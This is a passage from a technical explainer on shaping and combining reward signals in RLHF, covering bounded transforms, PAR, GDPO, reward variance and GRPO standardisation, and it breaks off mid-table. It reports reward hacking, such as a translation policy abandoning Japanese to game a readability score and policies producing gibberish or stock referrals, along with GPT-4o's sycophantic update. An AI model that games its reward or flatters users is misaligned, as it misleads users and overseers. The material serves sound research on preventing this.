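where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of recent scores across many prompts. The order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, and there is still no limit. Dividing by s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by s, except that s changes during the run. A single extreme score can also distort it. If 99 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one more answer scores 50, then s rises to about 5. The ordinary differences shrink to a fifth of their size, while the extreme answer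 still gets a reward of nearly 10.

Clipping replaces every score above an upper limit with that limit, and every score below a lower limit with the lower one. It preserves differences between scores within the limits but removes differences between scores beyond the same limit.

The last two formulas bend gradually. Both start by subtracting r_ref, the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

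log-sigmoid reward = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

sigmoid reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Both keep the order of the answers. The table applies each formula to a range of scores, with μ = 0, r_ref = 0 and s = 2.

| Score | Whitened | Clipped at ±4 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | −4 | −10.00 | 0.00005 |
| −5 | −2.5 | −4 | −5.01 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
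| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | −0.007 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Raising the score from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007 to either of the last two rewards. With β = 1, the raw gap of 5 points would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 148, but either transformation reduces that factor to less than 1.01.

The two differ at the bottom of the table. The log-sigmoid reward of a very bad answer is almost the same as its score, so training still strongly favours an answer at −5 over one at −10. The sigmoid is as flat there as at the top, so it gives both answers almost the same reward.

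Both nonlinear transforms are also sensitive to the scale of the reward model's scores, so its calibration matters. Doubling every score before whitening has no effect once s has adjusted, but doubling them before a sigmoid makes the reward level off at half the original score. If the scores are twice as large as people's choices justify, an answer that should beat the reference 73% of the time gets a reward of 0.88 instead of 0.73. It therefore makes sense to fit a temperature to the scores before applying either transform.

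### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive the log-sigmoid formula by changing the policy's goal to writing answers that meet a standard of quality, regardless of how far they exceed it.

Suppose someone sampled answers from the reference policy and kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, each answer's share of what remains would be proportional to π_ref(y) · P(good | y). An exponent makes the strength of this selection adjustable:

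target policy ∝ π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β).

The best policy for a reward u under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(u(y)/β). The two are the same if

u(y) = log P(good | y).

Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of that is sigmoid(r − r_ref). The reward is the log of this probability, log sigmoid(r − r_ref), which approaches its upper limit of 0 as the probability approaches 1.

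The raw score has no such limit. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, their raw scores differ by 2.3 points. With β = 1, training on the raw scores therefore multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10. If the reference is already a decent answer, few people would notice the difference between the two, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

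Subtracting the reference score is essential because the level of a reward model's scores on any one prompt is arbitrary. In the earlier example, the chemistry answers scored 1 and 3, and the poems scored 11 and 13. Without a reference, the log-sigmoid would shrink the 2-point gap to 0.26 for chemistry and 0.00001 for poetry, so the policy would learn almost nothing about poetry.

The reference also sets the point where the reward starts to flatten. If the reference is too low, rewards saturate while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, every answer falls on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation has no effect. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the supervised model and set the reference at the estimated score that 85% of its answers fall below. For harmlessness, they based the reference on variations of "I can't answer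 that".

Their experiments used models that are small by current standards, with 220-million-parameter reward models and the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They trained with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a range of KL coefficients, and compared policies at equal KL divergence. Matching the divergence matters because shrinking the reward also strengthens the KL penalty relative to it. At every divergence, and according to two separate judges, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate over the supervised model than the untransformed reward did.

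The transformed reward also made two shortcuts much rarer. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores told people to see a therapist, lawyer or other professional regardless of the question. At similar KL divergences, the transformed reward also produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score.

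### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), averages the sigmoid over M reference answers:

reward = (1/M) · Σ sigmoid(r − r_ref,m), for m from 1 to M.

The resulting reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer would beat a reference answer. StepFun's generative judge produces the same kind of reward by outputting its confidence that an answer would beat a fixed reference.

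Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. They want the bound because PPO's value network predicts very large rewards poorly, and its errors pass into the advantages. The sigmoid suits the second requirement because the policy starts as the model that generated the reference answers. Its first answers therefore score close to the references, where the curve is steepest.

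They also prove that the variance of the discounted rewards is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is PPO's discount factor. With their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is a million, so the theorem does little to explain the stability they observed. A simpler and better explanation is that a reward between 0 and 1, given once at the end of an answer, can't have a variance above 0.25.

The main experiment trained Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, using a KL coefficient of 0.005. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 with those of the supervised model the policy started from, and the comparison was adjusted for length.

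| Reward | Win rate after one pass |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10% |
| Whitened with a running mean and deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one running deviation of the running mean | 0.00% |
| Log-sigmoid, reference at the 85th percentile | 47.56% |
| Raw score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.67% |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 with a running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| PAR, ten references | 70.81% |

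Training on the raw score ruined the policy, which ended at 0%. When asked for help with a presentation on chip design in aerospace, it gave an answer that began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and continued in the same way. Two methods that change how the reward model is trained also ended at 0%.

Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean, so the upper limit rose as the policy learned to earn higher scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the reward at a fixed value, such as 5 points, which reduced over-optimisation considerably.

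The second-best method, rescaling by the running minimum and maximum, came within 4 percentage points of PAR, although at any moment it only subtracts one constant from the reward and divides by another. Much of PAR's advantage over the raw score may therefore come from shrinking the reward while keeping the same KL penalty and value network. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so applying it without changing β makes the penalty at least four times as strong relative to the score. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate of the policy trained on raw scores. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal KL divergence, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the curve's shape from that of its scale. Shape does seem to matter in longer training, because over a second pass the policy trained with the rescaled reward declined, while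 the one trained with PAR stayed fairly stable.

The table gives each policy's quality at the end of the run. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would see smaller differences, and Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little for peak quality. PAR mainly helps by keeping the policy near its peak for longer, which makes the choice of stopping point less critical. One reference answer worked about as well as ten, so PAR needs little extra sampling.

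How well the method works also depends on the algorithm and the model. With PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the win rate of Llama3.1-8B collapsed when it was trained on the raw score but stayed above 60% with PAR. The difference was smaller with GRPO, which has no value network to destabilise. Llama's win rate ended at about 62% with PAR and 52% with the raw score, while for Qwen3-4B-Base the raw score did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. GRPO also undoes part of the bounding, because it divides the transformed rewards by their standard deviation. In a group of two answers with different scores, the advantages are +1 and −1 however close the sigmoid has brought the rewards.

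### What a bounded reward gives up

The flattening that protects against exploits also shrinks the reward for real improvements. If a policy that already beats the reference answer 95% of the time finds an answer that would win 99% of the time, the raw score rises by 1.65 points but the sigmoid reward rises by only 0.04. The same 1.65-point rise centred on an even match would increase the sigmoid reward by 0.39. As the policy improves, more of its answers reach the flat part of the curve and the updates get smaller, which a later section covers.

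How much useful information is lost by bounding the reward depends on whether the reward model can distinguish between excellent answers. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, it mostly couldn't. The win probabilities implied by its scores matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 and were less reliable above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, so the exact score of an answer 5 or 10 points above the reference carried little information. Bounding would lose more with a reward model trained on many comparisons between excellent answers.

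Developers can restore some of the lost signal by replacing the reference answers with better ones as the policy improves. If the new references are too good, however, the sigmoid flattens at its lower end. When they score 5 points above the policy's typical answer, the slope is 38 times smaller than when the scores are equal, and the policy barely learns. The log-sigmoid keeps its full slope there, which is a reason to prefer it when many of the policy's answers are still bad. But it has no lower limit, so a few terrible answers can still produce very large negative rewards and disturb a value network. Adding a lower clip would fix this.

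### Clipping when users disagree

A single score per answer can also go wrong because users want different things. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B is better on average, by 0.70 to 0.36. Suppose also that each user chooses A with probability sigmoid(k · (value of A − value of B)), where k measures how closely choices follow values. With k = 1, only 42% of choices go to A, because the minority has a stronger preference and so chooses more consistently. With k = 20, even slight preferences decide most choices, and 53% go to A. The reward model then gives A the higher score, and no increasing transformation of the scores can reverse that order.

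*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average value divided by the trained policy's average value. A policy that always gives A has a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or 1.9. The paper proves that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k when users disagree.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up for the 2026 ICLR conference, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They attribute the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the reference policy writes. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two distributions. For example, B is about 3 if no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other. In what they consider a representative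 range of KL penalties, the distortion grows only in proportion to k · B, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to k, which is the best possible up to a constant.

According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, some loss is unavoidable when the compared answers differ from those of the model that reinforcement learning will start from, but the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The practical advice is to collect comparisons of that model's own answers. The result attributes the loss to the data, not to unclipped rewards, so it isn't a reason to clip. The guarantee also concerns the average over all users, so a minority could still do badly.

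### Adding rewards together

Developers often want answers that have several qualities, such as being helpful, harmless and short. They usually multiply the reward for each quality by a weight and add the results. The weights are misleading because a reward's influence on training also depends on how much it varies.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out this influence for GRPO. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

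(standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the sum).

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so its correlation is 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. The policy will mostly learn to raise the second reward, even if this lowers the first.

One experiment trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability formula penalised difficult Japanese words, and the policy eventually stopped using Japanese. It rewrote one sentence in simpler English and got a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini rated the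 trained model's translations better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

A small example shows the possible corrections. Each of four answers to a prompt has a learned quality score, and a program checks whether the answer follows the required format. The last three columns are GRPO-style advantages.

| Answer | Quality | Format | Plain sum | Format weighted by 5 | Standardised separately |
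|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.63 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −0.47 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.61 | −2.26 |

With the plain sum, the format check hardly matters, and training pushes hardest towards A, which fails it. Multiplying the check by 5 puts B first. But a fixed weight suits only one stage of training, because the check's standard deviation falls from 0.5 when half the answers pass to 0.1 when 99% pass. Switching to a reward model with larger scores would also require a new weight.

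Adding log-sigmoid rewards is another way to combine goals. If helpfulness and harmlessness are judged independently, the probability that an answer is both is the product of the two probabilities, so the sum of their logarithms is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on each property with one that wins 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The two answers' raw scores add up to the same total. With log-sigmoid rewards and β = 1, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, because an excellent score on one property can no longer make up for a bad one on the other.

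Adding transformed rewards changes which answer has the highest total, so it affects best-of-n too, unlike transforming a single reward. In best-of-n tests with up to 191 samples, and in PPO, the sum of transformed rewards improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores. The reference scores replace the weights. A lower reference score for harmlessness makes that reward saturate earlier and leaves more of the optimisation to helpfulness.

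### Standardising each reward separately

The method in the last column of the table, proposed by Ichihara and colleagues, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K. In the translation experiment, the method brought the Llama model's accuracy to 0.66 and its readability to 0.69, and raised the win rate to 68.8%.

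NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately, then whitens the summed advantages over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Its separate objection to GRPO is that different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two answers per prompt, and one answer fails both tests. GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other answer passes one test or both. Standardising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large when it passes both as when it passes one.

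A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs on a public test of tool use.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

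The third row is probably another case of the larger reward dominating. Ordinary GRPO partly prevents this. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, only the format reward varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales those differences to a standard deviation of one. Without the division, they stay small next to differences in the correctness reward.

Other researchers have standardised rewards separately when the rewards are of different kinds. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), on image generation, combines a Bradley-Terry reward model with a checklist of pass-or-fail questions about whether the image matches the prompt. It reports that the weights for a plain sum were extremely hard to tune, and that GDPO improved both measures, while training on either reward alone made the other worse. *ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to choose which language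 model should answer a question, also normalises the advantages for each dataset to stop datasets with larger rewards from dominating.

### The objection about weights

Standardising each reward separately can rank a answer with a lower total above one with a higher total. In the table, answer A has a total of 8 and answer C a total of 3, yet C gets the higher advantage. On this prompt, the quality scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 and the format check has one of 0.5, so passing the check is worth 6.3 points of quality. On a prompt where the quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be worth 1 point. If a developer decides that correct formatting is worth exactly one point of quality, separate standardisation changes that weighting from prompt to prompt.

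*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), an Alibaba technical report on a model that carries out tasks on phones, rejects GDPO for this reason. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, counts the same property as an advantage because training can then distinguish answers that reach the same total in different ways. The right choice depends on where the weights came from. If the rewards share a meaningful unit, the total is what the developer wants, and standardising distorts it. The scores of two separately trained reward models have no common unit, so there is no particular reason to preserve their raw total.

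Alibaba's team also found that ordinary GRPO can cancel the weights given to different parts of the reward. They give 1 point for a completed task and subtract a penalty for wasted steps, with a weight of, say, 0.1. When every answer in a group completes the task, only the penalty varies. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the 0.1, so saving a step gets as large an update as completing the task does in other groups.

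Their solution keeps the plain sum but sets a minimum for the divisor in groups where most answers succeed. The minimum is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate at which the efficiency penalty begins to apply, so it is 0.3 when p = 0.9. If the unweighted step penalty has a standard deviation of 0.2, a weight of 0.1 reduces that to 0.02, and the typical advantage falls from 1 to 0.07. Because the divisor stays at 0.3, halving the weight now halves the update.

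Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones, so the policy learned to keep answers short first. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. The cancelled weights partly explain this for GRPO, but the same happened with GDPO, which applies the weights after standardising.

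On AIME, a difficult maths competition, changing the length reward worked better than changing its weight. A short answer earned the second version of the reward only if it was also correct.

| Training | Short answers rewarded | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Always | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Always | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
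| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, about as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO did. Only the two changes together raised accuracy above the untrained model's.

### An added reward in GPT-4o

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of a new reward upsetting an existing balance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and gives the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one example. In an early assessment, the company believed that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.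 Lambert's summary, that the users' ratings had outweighed the other signals, is a stronger claim.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights or the spread of the rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether the new reward dominated because it varied more. But it could do harm without dominating. By the formula from Ichihara and colleagues, adding a second, uncorrelated reward of equal size lowers the first one's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71, and adding a third lowers it to 0.58, even if the first reward's weight stays the same. The first reward loses more influence if the new one also favours flattery that the first penalises. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial, but such tests can't show how much influence the main reward keeps once all the changes are combined.

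## When the policy's answers receive nearly equal scores

A sigmoid reward gives almost the same value to every answer that clearly beats the reference. Policy-gradient methods subtract an average from each reward, so they respond only to differences between answers. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however high the reward is.

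For one prompt, with r̄ as the average score of the policy's answers,

gradient of E[r] = E[ (r − r̄) · gradient of log π(y|x) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most

√Var(r) · √E[ ‖gradient of log π(y|x)‖² ].

The second factor doesn't depend on the rewards, so the gradient shrinks to zero as the reward variance does. Var(r) is the variance over answers the policy writes, and it equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. A large gap therefore has little effect if the policy rarely writes one of the answers. Suppose a good answer scores 1 and a bad one 0. The variance is 0.25 if the policy writes each half the time, but only 0.0099 if it writes the good one 1% of the time. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the two answers, the gradient equals the variance, so training starts about 25 times more slowly in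 the second case.

### How low variance slows training

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, rule this out. They show that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount is then at least

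constant × V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold reduction in V makes this minimum time ten times as long. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and the network.

The same limit applies to the gold reward, since a policy that hardly changes can't get much better by any measure. But it is only a lower limit on training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

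### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Pair accuracy depends on the order of the scores, and reward variance depends on how far apart they are. In a made-up example of how the two can conflict, the policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, and their gold rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Initial rise in gold reward |
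|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0011 |
| Flawed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.028 |

The last column gives the rate of improvement per unit of training time when each answer has its own adjustable logit. The flawed reward model ranks the worst answer above the middling one, but at first it improves the policy 25 times as fast as the accurate model does, because it scores the best answer, A, far above the others. With best-of-n, the accurate model would do at least as well as the flawed one, since best-of-n picks A even when its lead is only 0.01.

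Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for policies of this simple kind. For any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, because it can give nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Another reward model can order almost every pair wrongly and still work quickly if it scores one good answer, y, much higher than the rest. With 1,000 possible answers, such a model may order only 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the initial probability of y.

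Accuracy still matters. The theorem concerns the time to a first improvement, and an inaccurate reward model is more likely to make the policy worse later.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs, ranging from only pairs written by the initial policy to only pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between gold scores while keeping the scores in the same order.

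Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100 without separating the answers any better. The researchers therefore put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them, so a low variance in the table means that a reward model separates the policy's own answers poorly.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
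|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After the policy was trained with RLOO for one pass over the prompts, reward variance correlated with the rise in proxy reward at 0.982 and with the rise in gold reward at 0.834. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated with the rise in gold reward at −0.283. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the rise in gold reward, at 0.940.

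Training on the compressed gold reward, though it was perfectly accurate, raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies even worked better than training on the gold reward. This advantage did not last with longer training, as gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models generally reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

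The correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. That model accounts for much of the negative correlation with accuracy. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so those five can't show which of the two mattered. Better evidence comes from the gold reward and its compressed version, which had high accuracy and low variance and led to a slow start.

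Multiplying the rewards didn't change the pattern in preliminary tests. When the true gradient is small, random variation in the sampled answers can dominate its estimate, and a multiplier enlarges both the gradient and the variation. Training the reward model on pairs from the current policy looks more promising. In the table, it doubled the variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 7 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by 13 points, though mixing in 25% of the older data recovered most of that loss.

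### The best reward model depends on the policy

A reward model might clearly separate working programs from broken ones but give every working program about the same score. It would be useful for training a policy that often writes broken programs but nearly useless for one that rarely does. Razin and colleagues prove that two reward models can each be arbitrarily slower than the other at training some initial policies, even if all the policies start with the same average gold reward.

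They also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 65.4% to 90.9%. The reward model that raised the gold reward most varied by policy. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but the gold reward did not rise to match, since the high variance had made the policy learn the reward model's mistakes faster.

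A single leaderboard therefore can't identify the best reward model for every training run. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. For RLHF, results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model were trained from the same base model. Before training, a developer can use little compute to measure the variance in scores by sampling several answers per prompt from the policy they plan to train and scoring them with each candidate reward model.

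### Ties and saturation

With a reward of 0 or 1, all the sampled answers to a prompt often get the same score. If the policy succeeds with probability p and samples G answers, the chance of a tied group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If the policy solves a problem half the time, the answers in a group of eight will be all correct or all wrong, and so tie, 0.8% of the time. At a success rate of 95% or 5%, this rises to 66%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the same formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. They found that 44% of groups of eight would tie, as would 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, and larger groups would do little to prevent ties on these problems.

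Several papers, including *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), call this problem advantage collapse. Training makes it more common, because an improving policy gets every sampled answer right on more prompts. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies agents that operate phones, plotted the mean and standard deviation of each group's rewards. Before training, the groups were widely spread across the plot. Afterwards, many groups had little variation in reward, and these clustered most densely near a mean reward of 1.

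A conventional reward model outputs a continuous number, so different answers rarely tie exactly, although their scores can be very close. Judges that give grades or count satisfied criteria produce exact ties much more often. For example, one rubric for finding the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48 gave credit for the perimeter formula, the area in terms of one variable, a method of maximising it and the correct answer. Once every solution includes all four, they all get the same score, even if some explanations are elegant and others are clumsy.

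That rubric comes from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. They trained a single Qwen3-8B model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for grading the answers, in alternating phases of fixed length. A smaller, frozen model graded the answers. On 100 test prompts, the share of groups in which every answer received the same score was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. From step 500 to step 1,000, the average result on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

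The rise to 44% rests on one checkpoint with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so its size is uncertain. The cause of the ties is clearer. In a run with their own method, RACE, Chen and colleagues found that 24.5% of 32,653 groups were tied. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and every answer scored 0.2 or less in only 2.2%, so most ties came from answers that already satisfied the rubric. The average standard deviation of scores within a group also fell from 0.073 to 0.064 over training.

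### When the KL penalty acts alone

A tied group produces no reward gradient, but a KL penalty outside the reward still has one. Take a prompt with two possible answers, which the reference policy writes equally often, and suppose that training has moved the policy to 90% and 10%. If Δ is the score gap in favour of the common answer, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is

0.9 · 0.1 · (Δ − β · log 9).

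With β = 0.1, the reward and the penalty balance at a score gap of 0.22. If the gap is smaller, the penalty outweighs the reward and the policy moves back towards the reference. With a gap of zero, the policy would eventually return to giving each answer 50% of the time, even if it had correctly learned to prefer the common answer from an earlier version of the reward.

Putting the penalty inside the reward doesn't avoid this, and can make it worse under group standardisation. If the scores tie, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, and standardisation rescales those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small β is.

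In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act over several turns and sorted the prompts by reward variance into six groups of equal size. The gradient from the reward grew steadily with the variance, while the combined gradient from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus was about the same in every group. The KL and entropy terms therefore dominated the update on the prompts with the least variance.

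They argue that such updates cause "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning varies between samples but hardly depends on the prompt. They test for this by measuring how easily one can match a piece of reasoning to its prompt. The best version of this measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, whereas entropy measures, the usual warning sign, had slightly negative correlations.

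The gradient measurements are good evidence that the penalty can act almost alone. It is less certain that the KL part of the penalty leads to templated reasoning. The reference policy's answers depend on the prompt, so moving towards it should undo recent learning but not necessarily make all reasoning alike. An entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy towards a reference and seems a more likely cause, but the experiment measured the KL and entropy gradients together.

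### What division by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which appears to solve the problem of low variance but can also produce identical updates from very different groups.

| Scores | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2.01, 2, 2, 2 | 0.01, −0.003, −0.003, −0.003 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

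The first row might be one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the second might be four equally good answers with slightly different wording. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, often 0.0001 or less, but it makes little difference. At 0.0001, it lowers the advantages in the second row by only about 2%, and it halves them only when the gap between scores is as small as 0.0002.

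With two answers per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards leaves only the sign of the gap between them. *GradAlign* (2026) uses this to show that standardisation can change the direction of training as well as its speed. Suppose the policy writes three answers equally often, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient changes their logits in the proportions −4, −1 and 5. The middle answer becomes less likely because its reward is below the average of 1.33. With standardised pairs, the average update is in the proportions −1, 0 and 1. The middle answer's logit stays the same on average because it wins half its comparisons and the size of its loss to the best answer no longer counts.

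Standardisation cancels any multiplier on a prompt's rewards, so it also undoes deliberate changes to prompt weights, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes.

### How it amplifies noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as true quality plus an error,

r = f + e,

where e is independent of f and has variance τ². The variance of the scores is then Var(f) + τ², and after standardisation the error makes up this share of the variance of the advantages:

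τ² / (Var(f) + τ²).

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 on two prompts. On the first prompt, the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, so error accounts for 8% of the variance in scores. On the second, quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, so error accounts for 90%. Without dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, the error adds the same small amount to the updates from both prompts. Dividing makes its contribution to the variance of the advantages eleven times as large on the second prompt as on the first.

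With the same figures and normally distributed errors, the better of two answers gets the higher score 99% of the time if they differ in quality by 1, and 59% of the time if they differ by 0.1. When the worse answer gets the higher score, training moves the policy the wrong way. Standardisation gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, so the policy learns as strongly from a ranking that is right 59% of the time as from one that is right 99% of the time.

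Some of these errors are systematic. A reward model usually gives the same answer the same score each time, and it may consistently give higher scores to answers with an irrelevant feature, such as a cheerful opening. When the answers are otherwise equally good, this bias causes most of the variation in scores, and division scales that variation up to a full-sized update. Averaging over more prompts won't remove a bias that is present on all of them.

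### Evidence from noisy rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared GRPO with and without the division when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model scored eight answers per prompt. They repeated the comparison with two versions of the reward that also favoured variety among the answers, one measuring it by wording and the other by meaning. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

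| Reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
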